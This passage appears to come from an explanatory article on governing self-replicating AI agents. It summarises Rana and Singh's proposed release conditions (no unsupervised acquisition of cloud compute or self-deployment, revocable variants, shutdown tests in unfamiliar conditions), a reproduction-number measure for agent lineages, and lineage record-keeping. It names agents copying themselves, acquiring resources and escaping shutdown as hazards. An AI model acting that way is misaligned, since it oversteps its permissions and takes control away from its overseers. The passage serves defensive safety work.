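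Rana and Singh would also tie release to fixed conditions. An agent could not acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision, and developers would have to be able to revoke every variant. Shutdown tests would have to work in unfamiliar conditions. They call for measurable thresholds, but most of these conditions are prohibitions, and they give no figure for how much variation or selection is too much. They have not tried the assessment on a real deployment. One possible measure is the average number of lasting copies that each agent produces before people remove it, since a lineage grows only if that number is above one.

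Developers of high-impact agents would also have to keep records of how prompts, memories, tools and model versions descend from one another. Investigators could then trace a harmful trait through a commercial system, as Pilgrim and colleagues traced lineages in their experiment, and find other agents that inherited it.
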